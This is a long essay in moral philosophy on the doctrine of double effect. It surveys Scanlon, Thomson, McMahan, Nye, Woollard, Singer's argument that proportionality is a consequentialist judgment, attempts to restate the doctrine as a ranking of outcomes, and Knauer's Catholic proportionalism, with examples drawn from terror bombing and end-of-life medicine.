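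Scanlon treats the bombers the same way. In war, soldiers may use deadly force for a military objective if they take care to limit civilian casualties and the expected losses are proportionate. Frightening civilians does not count as a military objective. A raid that will both destroy a munitions plant and demoralise the country is permissible only if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

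Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, finds Scanlon's exclusion of terror from "military objective" ad hoc. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bombing of German cities, regarded the bombing mainly as a way to defeat the enemy. Cavanaugh suggests that the laws of war repeatedly ban attacks on civilians because the people who conduct wars find such attacks useful. Scanlon could say that "military objective" is a moral category, not a description of what wins wars, but he would then need a separate reason for leaving terror out of it.

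Scanlon tentatively suggests a constraint that does not depend on intention: the benefits others would gain from a person's death or injury cannot justify killing or injuring that person without their consent. Self-defence would have to be an exception, and Scanlon concedes that the looped-track trolley case causes trouble. With this constraint, proportionality would not decide everything even if intention were set aside. But the constraint looks much like the means condition without its reference to the agent's state of mind, and Scanlon does not claim to have fully defended it.

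Scanlon also accepts that intention sometimes matters indirectly. If you are telling a friend your strategy for winning an election, and the friend secretly intends to run against you, it is wrong for the friend to let you go on. The basic wrong is letting you talk under a false impression. Scanlon leaves open whether intention ever makes an act wrong in a more basic way.

### Answers to Thomson and Scanlon

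People disagree about how odd Thomson's imagined reply to the pilot is. McMahan says most people throughout history would not have found it odd at all. Uwe Steinhoff, whom Moschella (2023) discusses in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, sees no difference in permissibility when the cases differ only in intention.

McMahan denies that anyone has to examine his own intentions. A conscientious pilot usually won't have a settled intention to examine, because he is waiting to learn what is permissible before he forms one. The terror bomber already has a plan, and may want to know whether he may drop the bombs to terrorise the enemy. McMahan thinks we should tell him no, since Thomson agrees that terrorising the enemy cannot justify killing the children. That is a reasonable answer to the terror bomber's question, but Thomson would say he is asking the wrong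 question, because he can still ask whether he may drop the bombs at all.

Thomson makes the same point with Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may surely give it to her. If his intention made this impermissible, morality would seem to require him to let her die. McMahan replies that an act can be permissible given the facts and impermissible given what the agent believes. He holds that Alfred may not give her the medicine in order to kill her, but that if it is too expensive for him to have a duty to give it up, we should encourage him to give it to her anyway.

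McMahan argues that people are responsible mainly for their own intentions, and that preventing harm matters far more than preventing bad intentions in others. He would rather stop 101 people from stumbling off a cliff than stop a murderer from pushing 100 different people off one. He also thinks that a commander may send a skilled pilot who will bomb a facility only to kill children, if the alternative is a well-meaning pilot who will probably miss. It follows that a commander may order a raid that it would be wrong for the pilot to carry out.

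In a later book, *Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon, 2008), Scanlon argued that questions about permissibility concern options people can choose between, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. He imagines a politician who hates a man in mortal danger and would be happy to see him die. She saves him only because his heir is her opponent and would spend the inheritance on campaigning. She is surely permitted to save him, and telling her to do it for a better reason would be useless because she can't see the force of one.

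McMahan answers that people don't have to act for good reasons, only avoid acting for wrongful ones, and that wanting an opponent to have less money is not wrongful. He also thinks the argument proves too much. Suppose someone could easily save a stranger but does not care about her and has nothing to gain. This person cannot see the only reason to save her. On Scanlon's view, it seems they could not choose to save her, and so did nothing wrong in letting her die.

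Cavanaugh objects that the politician is not a competent moral agent, and that we should not fit our standards for acts to people who cannot respond to ordinary reasons. Scanlon's own theory asks what people could reasonably reject if they were suitably motivated. Cavanaugh also offers a parody in which Robynne Hood has a good reason, helping the poor, but can act on it only by stealing. If we must never tell the politician to give up a right act because her reason is bad, by the same logic we must never tell Robynne to give up a good reason because her act is wrong. Cavanaugh thinks both arguments are unsound.

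Cavanaugh also denies that the doctrine implies the politician should let the man die. He would tell her to go ahead with the rescue, though she would then act "permissibly and wrongly," because a defective agent produces a defective act. Aquinas discussed a similar case, in which someone has a duty to give alms but would do it only out of vanity, and therefore sins whether he gives or not.

This is close to Scanlon's verdict, except that Cavanaugh finds a flaw in the act as well as in how the agent decides. It also raises the question of why the terror bomber's raid isn't permissible but flawed in the same way. Cavanaugh points out that defenders typically apply the doctrine to acts that nobody has a duty to perform. We can tell a terror bomber to stay at home without telling him to neglect a duty, though this would not help if he had a duty to fly the raid.

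The argument from choice is weaker against means than against ends. People can't make themselves care about a stranger by deciding to, but they can choose between plans, and a plan includes its means. McMahan notes that someone considering bombing the facility can decide whether to pursue a just cause as a tactical bomber or a terror bomber.

In *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, Markoč (2016) agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intentions do not in themselves affect permissibility, but finds their best-known arguments flawed. These include the arguments from oddness and choice, and the charge that people who think intentions matter confuse judging acts with judging people. He thinks the strongest evidence against their view is that every attempt to explain why intentions should matter has failed.

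### Why intention might matter

One explanation is Quinn's idea that the terror bomber treats people as available for his purposes. In his *Reply to Boyle's "Who is entitled to Double Effect?"* (1994), Quinn says more exactly that the terror bomber, by making the civilians part of his strategy, subordinates them to purposes they rightfully reject or could not rightfully accept. Quinn did not think that "using" people was always the right description, since the man stuck in the cave, for example, is an obstacle to the others and of no use to them.

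If Quinn is right, intention matters because of the victims' rights. Kamm denies that they have such rights. She thinks that if a tactical bomber could permissibly drop the same bombs, the children would have no claim that the terror bomber refrain merely because his reason is bad, since the raid would affect them in the same way.

McMahan tests this with a case he calls the Altruistic Killer. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could stop her by shooting her, but your gun's recoil would break several of your bones, so you have no duty to do it. You then realise that the man's organs could save several people, and that the murderer may damage them. You shoot the man in the head yourself, breaking your bones. He would have died at that moment anyway, so you have not made things worse for him, but it still seems wrong to kill him.

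Thomson and Kamm can explain this by saying that killing is worse than letting die. But whether an agent kills or lets die is, like intention, a fact about the agent that makes no difference to how the victim fares, so they cannot dismiss intention for that reason. McMahan's argument works against them, but not against a consequentialist, who can give up both distinctions.

Reibetanz (1998) argues that Quinn's rationale would condemn some of the acts that the doctrine is supposed to permit. If certain reasons are so offensive that acting on them is wrong, then any act done for those reasons is wrong. But people can have these reasons for doing the permitted acts too.

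Natural-law philosophers look for the answer in the will of the person who acts. Moschella explains Grisez, Boyle and Finnis's theory that human flourishing consists of certain basic goods, including life, knowledge and friendship. On this view, people act morally when their choices are compatible with everyone's fulfilment in all these goods. Someone who chooses to destroy one of them, even as a means, sets their will against it.

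On this theory, people shape themselves by what they choose. Grisez wrote that someone who intends to kill "accepts the identity of killer," whereas someone who intends only to protect their own life need not. Regret makes no difference, as in Moschella's example of a spy who sadly decides to kill his girlfriend because she has found out who he is. Moschella adds that we fully control what we choose but not what follows from it, so it makes sense for the strictest rules to govern choice.

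Her other argument is that nobody can avoid damaging basic goods as a side effect. If you turn down dinner with friends to finish a paper, you harm your friendships a little. An absolute ban on damaging any basic good, intentionally or not, would therefore be impossible to obey. This argument extends Anscombe's point about roads and ships, and like hers it mainly helps absolutists.

The claim about character is harder to assess. Moschella says it is a conceptual claim about the will, not a psychological one, so evidence about how bombing raids change pilots would not settle it. But accepting a harm is also a decision. The tactical bomber decides that the plant is worth the children's lives, and it is hard to believe that this decision does not shape his character. Moschella does hold people responsible for the side effects they accept. She needs to show both that choosing a death shapes people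 differently from accepting one and that the difference matters enough to decide whether others live or die.

### Causal role without state of mind

Howard Nye thinks that no difference in the agent's mind could be important enough to make an act wrong. *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* begins with a problem for people who rely only on the distinction between doing and allowing. Suppose that you may not push a man in front of a trolley to save five, but may keep quiet while Alastair creeps up and pushes him. You would seem to care more about not killing the man yourself than about the man. Nye thinks that letting Alastair do it is also wrong, because you would still be saving the five by means of the man's death. That is the basic idea of double effect. But if the explanation is that you must not intend the death, you would seem to care more about the purity of your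 intentions than about the man.

Nye illustrates this with a group of mind-readers called the Impurity Police. You can save either five drowning swimmers or a sixth, who is your rival, and you are going to save the five. The Impurity Police will rescue an extra child, but only if you save the five partly with the intention that your rival die. The case assumes that you can choose your intentions. Refusing to form this one would let the child die without helping your rival, and Nye thinks refusing would be "monstrous."

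If so, avoiding a bad intention matters less than saving one life. But Nye thinks it is wrong to let the man be pushed even when this would save one more life than the alternative, so the bad intention cannot be what makes it wrong. An absolutist would apparently have to let the child die. A defender of the comparative version could agree to save the child, but would need to explain why one extra life outweighs the bad intention here and not in the trolley case.

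Nye's version of the doctrine keeps the causal structure but drops the state of mind. It holds that helping some people at the expense of others is harder to justify than helping some people instead of others. If you discovered that a food you had been buying, Soylent Green, was made out of children, you would conclude that there had been a powerful case against buying it all along, even though you had never intended to harm them.

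On a crude version of this view, an act is worse if someone benefits from the harm. Nye imagines that you can save either two swimmers or one, and that if the one drowns, three hospital patients will get his organs. It would be absurd to conclude that the patients' benefit makes it wrong to save the two.

Nye therefore treats the causal structure as weakening the reasons in favour of an act, not as a reason against it. He compares this to a promise made under duress, where the duress takes away much of your reason to keep the promise but doesn't give you a reason to break it. Similarly, benefits that come at someone's expense count for much less. The two swimmers are reason enough to let the one drown, and the three patients add very little. In the trolley case, all the benefits come at the man's expense, so they count for little against his life. For serious harms, Nye suggests that only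 an "absolutely ridiculously crazily greater" amount of good would be enough.

This turns the means condition into a rule about which benefits to weigh against the harm, and how heavily. The rule resembles Scanlon's tentative constraint, but Nye objects that Scanlon merely assumes a duty to save the patient whose organs others need.

Nye cannot keep all the standard verdicts. If two raids have the same effects for the same causal reasons, he must judge them alike, whatever the pilots intend. He accepts this, and also doubts that turning the trolley, or bombing that kills civilians as a side effect, is as easy to justify as many assume. He still has to explain what makes a benefit come at someone's expense, which raises the closeness problem again, and he takes his tentative answers from Quinn. He thinks the principle that such benefits count for less is as basic as the principle that we have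 reason to help others, and needs no further justification.

### Giving up every distinction

In *Double effect, doing and allowing, and the relaxed nonconsequentialist*, Fiona Woollard argues that philosophers who doubt both double effect and the distinction between doing and allowing can't go on rejecting consequentialism, as they expect to. Non-consequentialists believe we should respect some values and not just promote them. For example, respecting honesty means refusing to lie even if a lie would reduce the total amount of misrepresentation in the world.

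A rule against lying makes sense only if we can distinguish my lies from other misrepresentations I could have prevented. My lies are the ones I intend and bring about. Without any distinction between intending and foreseeing, or between doing and allowing, the rule becomes one against letting misrepresentation happen, which is an instruction to minimise it. Likewise, the rule against killing becomes an instruction to minimise deaths. The resulting theory could still give weight to special relationships. It could require a lecturer to ensure that her own students are taught, but not to teach them herself.

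The argument is persuasive, but it does not show that intention can make an act wrong. Woollard allows for "replacements" of double effect, which explain the usual cases by some other distinction among the consequences of an agent's actions. Nye's version would be one such replacement. Foot could also avoid sliding into consequentialism by relying only on the distinction between doing and allowing.

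Woollard thinks Foot would still need something like double effect. Suppose zombies are attacking you and Fred. In one case, you keep your only gun to defend yourself, and Fred dies. In another, you have plenty of guns but cannot shoot your way out, and you refuse to throw Fred one because you can escape while the zombies eat him. Both times you allow Fred to die to save your own life, but only the second refusal seems wrong. Foot's example of the beggar raised the same difficulty.

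Woollard adapts an argument of Shelly Kagan's to show that double effect in turn needs the distinction between doing and allowing harm. In one case, someone sets off a smoke bomb to clear mosquitoes from their garden, and the smoke pollutes a river and kills an old man in the next town. In a second case, the smoke is harmless, but the money spent on the bomb could have bought the old man a water filter that would have saved his life. The harm and the benefit are the same in both cases, and nobody intends the death. Most people would condemn only the poisoning. Kagan, who rejects the distinction between doing and allowing, took this as an argument against double effect. Woollard concludes that double effect and that distinction support each other, and that a proportionate reason cannot be a fixed ratio of benefit to harm.

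## Singer's argument that proportionality is a consequentialist judgment

Even if intention can make an act wrong, defenders of the doctrine must still explain which side effects people may cause. The means condition concerns only intended harms, so they have to rely on the proportionality condition. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argues that anyone who applies this condition is making a consequentialist judgment.

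### The polluted river

Singer presents the argument in a chapter on euthanasia in *Practical Ethics* (second edition, 1993). He describes an 83-year-old woman with advanced dementia, whose nursing home gives such patients antibiotics for their first three infections but not for later ones. He then asks why a doctor who withholds antibiotics, knowing that the patient will die, is practising good medicine, while a doctor who gives her a lethal injection is a murderer.

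Some people answer that the two doctors have different intentions. The one who withholds treatment aims to spare the patient more suffering, and her death is a side effect. Singer calls this distinction "contrived." He says we cannot avoid responsibility by directing our intention at one effect rather than another, and that if we foresee both effects, we have to answer for both. (In a later edition he adds that people can easily misuse the doctrine, and mentions events at a New Orleans hospital after Hurricane Katrina.)

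Singer's example is a chemical company that wants to dump toxic waste in the nearest river because that is the cheapest way to dispose of it. The executives might say that they directly intended only to make the factory more efficient, which promotes employment and keeps down the cost of living, and that the pollution was an unwanted side effect. He expects defenders of the doctrine to reject this excuse. But to reject it, he argues, they have to judge that the damage to the river is out of proportion to the gains. He concludes that "a consequentialist judgment lurks behind the doctrine of double effect."

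Singer makes the same point about medicine, where doctors normally put saving life ahead of relieving pain. If they give a patient pain relief that will shorten her life, he argues, they must have judged her prospects of an acceptable life to be so poor that relief matters more. He calls this a "disguised quality of life judgment," though the doctors may believe that they are upholding the sanctity of life.

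The river argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for every effect they foresee, so they cannot excuse a harm just by calling it a side effect.
2. Defenders of the doctrine agree that some side effects, such as the pollution of the river, are inexcusable.
3. They can explain why only by judging that the harm is too great for the benefit.
4. That is a consequentialist judgment.

Defenders can accept the first two steps. They already think that a side effect can be inexcusable, as in Foot's case of the merchants who sold poisonous oil. So the river case is consistent with the doctrine, because the proportionality condition rules the act out.

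The third step is less secure. Defenders might say that dumping poison in a river that other people use violates their rights, which makes it wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. They could also appeal to the minimisation condition. The company chose the river because it was cheap, which suggests that it could have paid for safer disposal. But these answers don't work in every case. Suppose that the people downstream have no right to clean water, that safer disposal would bankrupt the factory, and that the factory makes a drug thousands of people need. One such case is enough for Singer's argument, because somebody has to decide whether the drug is worth the damage.

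### Kuhse on responsibility

For a fuller argument, Singer refers readers to his colleague Helga Kuhse's book *The Sanctity-of-Life Doctrine in Medicine* (1987), which takes a similar claim about responsibility further. In a passage that Oakley and Cocking quote in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994), Kuhse argues that people are responsible for the consequences they foresee because they bring them about voluntarily and deliberately. Whether a death was a means or a side effect then makes no difference, because either way the agent "freely chooses to bring about a state of affairs" that includes the death over one that does not.

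On this view, a doctor who gives a fatal dose to relieve pain and a doctor who gives it to kill make the same choice, because both prefer that the patient be dead and out of pain rather than alive and suffering. If that preference is all that matters, we can judge the two doctors only by comparing the two outcomes, as a consequentialist would. The river argument shows at most that defenders of the doctrine compare outcomes at one stage.

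Oakley and Cocking reply that even if people are equally responsible for what they intend and what they foresee, it does not follow that the acts are morally equivalent. This seems right. Someone can be just as responsible for telling a friend a hurtful truth as for telling her a hurtful lie, and the lie may still be worse. (Oakley and Cocking are not defending the doctrine, which they consider an inadequate account of why intention matters.)

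They also cite Suzanne Uniacke, who pointed out in 1984 that the doctrine does not treat people as less responsible for a harm they foresaw but did not intend. The proportionality condition would make little sense otherwise, since nobody needs a serious reason for causing something they don't have to answer for.

Singer's complaint that the distinction between intended and foreseen effects is contrived is stronger against people who think they can choose their intentions by what they tell themselves. Chappell, in *What have I done?* (2013), agrees that people can't choose their intentions this way, but denies that they therefore intend everything they foresee. Chappell went for a bike ride knowing it would mean missing any phone calls. Chappell had sometimes gone cycling in order to miss calls, but not that day. In cases like this, the distinction is ordinary rather than contrived.

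### Whether the doctrine is just consequentialism

People who say that the doctrine is secretly consequentialist may mean that the whole doctrine is consequentialism under another name, or only that it contains one consequentialist step. They may also be accusing its users of inconsistency, on the grounds that someone who judges patients' quality of life cannot also hold that all lives have equal worth. Singer's text supports the last two accusations more directly than the first.

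The whole doctrine would be consequentialism only if its other conditions never changed a verdict. The philosopher David Oderberg replies to Singer, in his book *Moral Theory*, that weighing consequences is only "a fractional part of moral theory." In most cases, he says, the moral issues are more complex than a comparison of quantities. Where weighing does matter, it comes after the agent has met every other moral requirement. It can sometimes tip the balance in favour of an action, but "it can never turn a bad action into a good one." Someone who applies the doctrine to a terror raid therefore rejects it without counting the lives it would save. (Some Catholic theologians, the proportionalists, did make the weighing decisive, and Oderberg's reply does not cover them.)

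Khatchadourian (1988), in *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?*, argues that the minimisation condition creates a dilemma for the doctrine's defenders. Without the condition, he says, the doctrine is severely weakened, because it would allow a bomber to kill more civilians than necessary. But he considers the condition purely consequentialist, and thinks adding it makes the distinction between intended and unintended effects superfluous.

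To show that the distinction is superfluous, Khatchadourian, who is not a pure consequentialist, describes a pregnant woman who will die or become seriously ill unless she has an abortion. He argues that someone following the doctrine would have to decide whose life is the greater good and save it, as a consequentialist would. His argument assumes that the death of the fetus would be a side effect, but traditional defenders usually count it as intended, so they would forbid the abortion without comparing the two lives. Khatchadourian also concedes that the minimisation condition is a very restricted form of the consequentialist principle. It compares only different ways of reaching a particular goal, whereas a consequentialist might tell the agent to pursue another goal.

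### Four options for a commander

An example with numbers makes the differences clearer. Suppose a commander has four options: a terror raid on a city, a daytime raid on a munitions factory when the streets nearby are crowded, a night raid on the same factory, or no raid. The night raid would kill fewer people than the daytime raid but do less damage, so the factory would reopen sooner. Assume that the numbers are certain, that only lives matter, and that the people "saved" would die if there were no raid.

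| Option | Saved | Killed | Net lives | Maximising net lives | Absolutist version of the doctrine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Terror raid | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | Required | Forbidden |
| Factory raid by day | 600 | 100 | 500 | Wrong | Depends on a further weighing |
| Factory raid by night | 500 | 20 | 480 | Wrong | Permitted, if 500 lives are a proportionate reason |
| No raid | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Permitted |

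A consequentialist who wants to maximise net lives must order the terror raid. An absolutist must refuse.

On the comparative version, the verdict depends on how much more an intended death counts. Suppose its defenders multiply intended deaths by some number. If they multiply by three, the terror raid scores 700, still better than either factory raid. If they multiply by five, the terror raid scores 500, level with the day raid. It falls behind both factory raids only when the multiplier is more than 5.2. Defenders do not have to use a multiplier, but the example shows that a weak presumption against intended harm can leave them agreeing with the consequentialist.

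The two approaches still differ if the terror raid is not an option. The consequentialist must then order the day raid, because 500 is more than 480. The doctrine does not require the commander to bomb anything, because it concerns what people may do. Giebel (2016) states the proportionality condition as having "at least as serious a reason" to pursue the good as to avoid the bad effect. An act can meet this threshold without being the best one available. So if saving 500 people is a serious enough reason to cause 20 deaths, the commander may order the night raid but may also call it off. The commander might have a duty to protect the people who would otherwise die, but that duty would not come from the doctrine.

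So Oderberg is right that the doctrine is not consequentialism, provided that the means condition excludes the terror raid. If people could get round that condition by redescribing their intentions, only proportionality would limit them, which Chappell calls "grist to the consequentialist's mill."

Chappell answers the closeness problem by saying that our shared understanding of actions determines what people intend. Someone who knowingly fires a gun at another person's head intends to kill, whatever he tells himself. Defenders of the doctrine do not have to accept this answer, but they need some answer to the problem before they can rely on Oderberg's reply.

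### The choice between day and night

If the two factory raids did the same amount of good, the minimisation condition would require the commander to bomb at night. But the night raid kills 80 fewer people and saves 100 fewer. Whether it is a less harmful way of achieving the same good depends on how we describe the good. If the aim is to put the factory out of action for a while, the night raid achieves it and the commander should choose that raid, but if the aim is to save 600 people, only the day raid achieves it.

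The proportionality condition can also give two answers. Taken as a whole, the day raid saves six people for each one it kills. Compared with the night raid, it saves 100 more people and kills 80 more, or only 1.25 saved for each one killed. Someone could consistently accept the first ratio and reject the second, perhaps because they accept Foot's view of negative duties, and so bomb at night even though bombing by day saves 20 more lives on balance. Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some loss to protect civilians also favours the night raid.

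Whichever raid they choose, they have to compare the extra lives saved with the extra lives lost. The deaths in either raid would be side effects, so intention cannot determine which raid to choose. Singer is right that the doctrine needs this kind of judgment.

Proportionality is a consequentialist judgment if that means only a judgment about consequences, but people who reject consequentialism make such judgments all the time. Someone who believes in keeping promises will still miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. Non-consequentialists reject the claim that only consequences matter. The commander who chooses the night raid because killing is worse than failing to save is weighing consequences, but not as a consequentialist who maximises net lives would. Some defenders of the doctrine go further and deny that proportionality is a matter of adding up goods and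 harms at all.

A defender of the doctrine can concede that it contains one consequentialist step and still oppose euthanasia. Kamm observes that people who allow doctors to give morphine for pain, but not in order to kill, accept in both cases that relief is the greater good and death the lesser evil. They object only to the intention. To refute that objection, Singer needs his separate claim that intention makes no difference. But defenders who make the concession can no longer criticize consequentialists for weighing a death against other goods.

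### Restating the doctrine as a ranking of outcomes

Critics can also argue that the whole doctrine is consequentialist, because they can restate it as a ranking of outcomes. Philosophers call this "consequentializing" a theory. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Portmore describes the method as taking whatever the theory considers relevant to whether an act is right and treating it as relevant to how outcomes rank. An "outcome" here includes everything that would be true if the person did the act, not just what happens afterwards, so it can include the fact that someone told a lie.

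The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* constructs a consequentialist version of the theory that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wants people to obey the Ten Commandments. This version ranks any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any outcome in which the agent breaks none. Both theories forbid the same acts, but for different reasons.

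The doctrine of double effect is harder to restate because it can leave several options open. Consequentializers have handled optional acts with two rankings, counting an act as permissible unless some alternative beats it on both. For the commander, one ranking might go by net lives and the other by how few people the raid kills, with terror raids at the bottom of both whatever they achieve. The day raid then beats the night raid on net lives but loses on deaths, while calling off the raid beats both factory raids on deaths but loses on net lives. All three options are permissible because none beats another on both rankings. The terror raid is impermissible because all three beat it on both.

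These rankings also include a simple minimisation condition. If a different approach by day would save the same 600 people and kill only 90, it would rank above the original day raid in both rankings, and the original raid would be impermissible.

To match the absolutist version, the rankings also have to differ from person to person. Suppose a pilot can stop two other pilots from flying terror raids only by flying a similar one himself. If everyone ranked the raids in the same way, two would be worse than one, and he would have to fly. An absolutist says that he must not, so the pilot has to rank the outcome in which he flies as worse than the one in which the other two do. Consequentializers justify this ranking by saying that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

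Critics can therefore truthfully say that some form of consequentialism gives the doctrine's verdicts, but the same is true of a great many moral theories. Portmore argues that his recipe works for any plausible one. The encyclopedia notes that the method also works in reverse. On one interpretation, Kantians believe that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity. One can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by adding that an act shows proper respect if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. It would be silly to conclude that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham was a Kantian.

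Some philosophers, including Jamie Dreier, think that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory in different notation, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two ways of stating a temperature. If so, calling the doctrine consequentialist is a weak objection, since we could equally call Singer's own theory non-consequentialist.

If Dreier is wrong, the two theories differ in how they explain their verdicts. Defenders of the doctrine think the terror raid is wrong because it uses people's deaths as a means, whereas in the restated theory it is wrong because its outcome ranks last. But the outcome ranks last only because whoever drew up the ranking started from the doctrine's verdict. So restating the doctrine this way doesn't show that its defenders were making such a calculation all along.

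In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), Schroeder thinks it matters more whether we should restate theories this way than whether we can. There can be practical reasons to do it. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who consequentializes his own theory to apply decision theory when people have imperfect information. Lazar calls his interest "purely instrumental" and still considers the theory non-consequentialist.

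Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some theories cannot be put into consequentialist form. For example, a theory might hold that in some situations every available act is wrong, but a consequentialist ranking will normally include at least one act that no alternative ranks above. This argument probably does not help defenders of the doctrine. They usually think that people can always avoid intending an innocent person's death, even if they cannot avoid causing one, so their theory should not produce such dilemmas.

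### Equal worth and quality of life

The accusation of inconsistency concerns people who use the doctrine to justify pain relief and also believe in the sanctity of life. It has little force in the bombing example, because a commander who compares 600 lives with 100 counts each person once, which is a way of treating them as equals.

Kuhse attacks the view that all human lives are equally valuable and inviolable, and that doctors should not base life-and-death decisions on the quality of a patient's life. She argues that such quality-of-life judgments are ubiquitous. Anyone who accepts this whole view is inconsistent if they make even one of them. Singer thinks they do so whenever they put relieving pain ahead of prolonging life, because that choice can only rest on the patient's poor prospects.

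Doctors can consider more than quality of life when they judge whether a dangerous dose is proportionate. A drug that shortens a dying patient's life by a few hours is very different from one that shortens the life of a patient with kidney stones by forty years. Doctors can also consider whether something safer would relieve the pain, and what the patient wants. But Singer can hold these factors constant. Two patients might each have a month to live, want the same treatment and be unable to take anything safer, while one is in agony and the other has a slight ache. A sensible doctor would consider a dangerous dose only for the patient in agony, because that patient's month will be so much worse. This is a judgment about quality of life, even if the doctor would not call it one.

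Whether the judgment that Singer describes conflicts with equal worth depends on what is supposed to be equal. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Submission to the Select Committee of the House of Lords* sets out a traditional view, on which all human beings have the same dignity because of the nature they share. On this view, the core of the sanctity of life is that nobody should ever intentionally kill an innocent person, whether by an act or by an omission. This does not imply that every month of life is equally good for the person living it, or that doctors must always prolong life. A month of agony can be worth less to a patient than a comfortable month without the patient being worth any less. A doctor can therefore hold this view and still make Singer's judgment, unless the doctor also rejects all judgments about quality of life.

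Singer has better evidence of inconsistency in the related distinction between "ordinary" treatment, which doctors must provide, and "extraordinary" treatment, which is optional. When he and Kuhse surveyed Australian paediatricians and obstetricians, some thought even antibiotics could be extraordinary. He also discusses Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in New Jersey who was in a coma and on a respirator. A Catholic bishop testified that the respirator was extraordinary because she had no hope of recovery. Singer says the same machine would have been ordinary if the doctors had expected her to recover.

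A defender could reply that the bishop was assessing what the respirator could do for Quinlan, not what she was worth. But everyone believed that the respirator was keeping her alive. It is hard to call that an insufficient benefit without making some judgment about the value of being alive in her condition. (She went on breathing after doctors removed it, and lived for another nine years.)

In 2004, Pope John Paul II took the stricter position that doctors must not withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a vegetative state, because providing food and water is not a medical act. Singer finds this hard to believe, since inserting a feeding tube takes medical training. The pope's rule avoids judging the patient's quality of life, but it covers only food and water. Doctors deciding how much risk to take to relieve pain still have to consider how bad the pain is.

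## Proportionalism: theologians who made weighing the whole test

Singer argued that the doctrine of double effect rests on a hidden consequentialist judgment. In the 1960s and 1970s a group of Catholic theologians reached a similar conclusion but did not see it as an objection. They thought that Catholic moralists had been weighing goods against evils for centuries and should admit it. Their view, which critics named proportionalism, holds that someone may cause a harm such as a death, even as a means to a good end, if they have a proportionate reason.

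### Knauer's argument

The German Jesuit Peter Knauer started the movement with a 1965 article in French. In a reworked English version, *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect* (1967), he complained that the handbooks used the principle only for hairsplitting. He called it "the fundamental principle of all morality" because choosing one value always means giving up another, so everyone who acts brings about something bad and has to justify it.

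Knauer thought that moralists had often stretched the traditional conditions to get the answer they wanted. Melchin (1990), in *Revisionists, Deontologists, and the Structure of Moral Understanding*, describes Knauer's example of a man who jumps from a high window to escape a fire. Moralists permitted the jump by treating the fatal fall as an indirect effect. Knauer agreed that the man may jump, but found it artificial to separate the jump from the death. The example is weaker than he supposed, because the death is plainly a side effect on Duff's test of failure. The man would have escaped the fire just as well if he had landed safely.

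Amputation is a better example, since the surgeon cannot succeed without removing the limb. Knauer held that the surgeon wills only the removal of an obstacle to health, and that it is morally accidental that the obstacle is a limb. Kaczor (1998) explains in *Double-Effect Reasoning from Jean Pierre Gury to Peter Knauer* that this answer relies on two senses of intention. People psychologically intend whatever they choose as an end or a means, but what they intend morally depends on whether they have a proportionate reason. The surgeon, who has such a reason, intends the loss of the limb psychologically but not morally.

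Knauer's argument then runs as follows:

1. People morally intend an evil that they cause only if they lack a proportionate reason for causing it.
2. So if they have a proportionate reason, the evil lies outside their moral intention, even if they used it as a means.
3. So anyone who satisfies the proportionality condition also satisfies the conditions about intention and means.

Knauer keeps only one of the four traditional conditions, proportionality. He drops the first, that the act must not be wrong in itself, because the principle is supposed to help us find out whether the act is wrong. He merges the means condition into the ban on intending the bad effect, since people intend their means, and then merges that ban into proportionality.

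Knauer thinks a reason is proportionate only if the act does not undermine, "in the long run and on the whole," the value it is meant to achieve, so a larger quantity of good is not enough. A student who studies without rest or food will end up learning less. We may tolerate deaths in traffic accidents only because abolishing traffic would kill even more people, for example by starvation. The agent must also consider the value in general terms, as life or wealth rather than "my life" or "my wealth." Killing to protect life can pass this test, but killing to take someone's money contradicts its purpose.

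Knauer's test is stricter than it first appears, because it stops people from trading one kind of good for another whenever the exchange looks worthwhile. But it gives little protection when the same good is on both sides. The commander's terror raid would save far more people than it killed, so unless it leads to more deaths later, it does not undermine the value of life on the whole and seems to pass. By the same reasoning, Foot's judge could frame an innocent man to stop a riot. Knauer might reply that such executions destroy trust in the courts and lead to more deaths in the end, but the case against the judge would then depend on that prediction.

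### Does this explain intention or abolish it?

The traditional doctrine uses intention to help explain why an act is wrong. Knauer reverses the order, determining what the agent intended by whether the agent has a good enough reason.

Suppose the terror bomber has worked out when the school will be full and which bombs will kill the children. He then learns that the raid will save only fifty people, not a thousand. His plan for killing the children has not changed, yet on Knauer's account he has started to intend their deaths. On the same account, if the tactical bomber learns that his munitions plant is unimportant and bombs it anyway, he morally intends the deaths of children he hoped would be away that day.

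Cavanaugh (1995), in *Aquinas and the Historical Roots of Proportionalism*, objects that we find out what people intend by asking how they deliberated, not how much good they did. He adds that we learn the concept of intention from ordinary cases in which nobody causes any evil, such as intending to catch a train, and that Knauer's account does not help to explain intention in these cases.

Knauer could answer that he was never describing psychology, and that moralists who called a harm "directly intended" were already making a moral judgment. This reply has some merit, since even Duff admitted that moral views sometimes affect what counts as intended. But if "intended" only records the verdict that a harm is unjustified, it cannot also be a reason for that verdict, and Knauer has kept the word while losing the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm.

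Richard McCormick, an American Jesuit who became proportionalism's best-known defender in the United States, largely agreed with this criticism. According to Cavanaugh, McCormick thought Knauer had emptied the concept of intention, and preferred to say that people may do evil intentionally for a great enough good. The German Jesuit Bruno Schüller also accepted that there is a real difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it, but denied that it matters morally when the harm is something like death or pain. (He made an exception for intending that another person should sin.)

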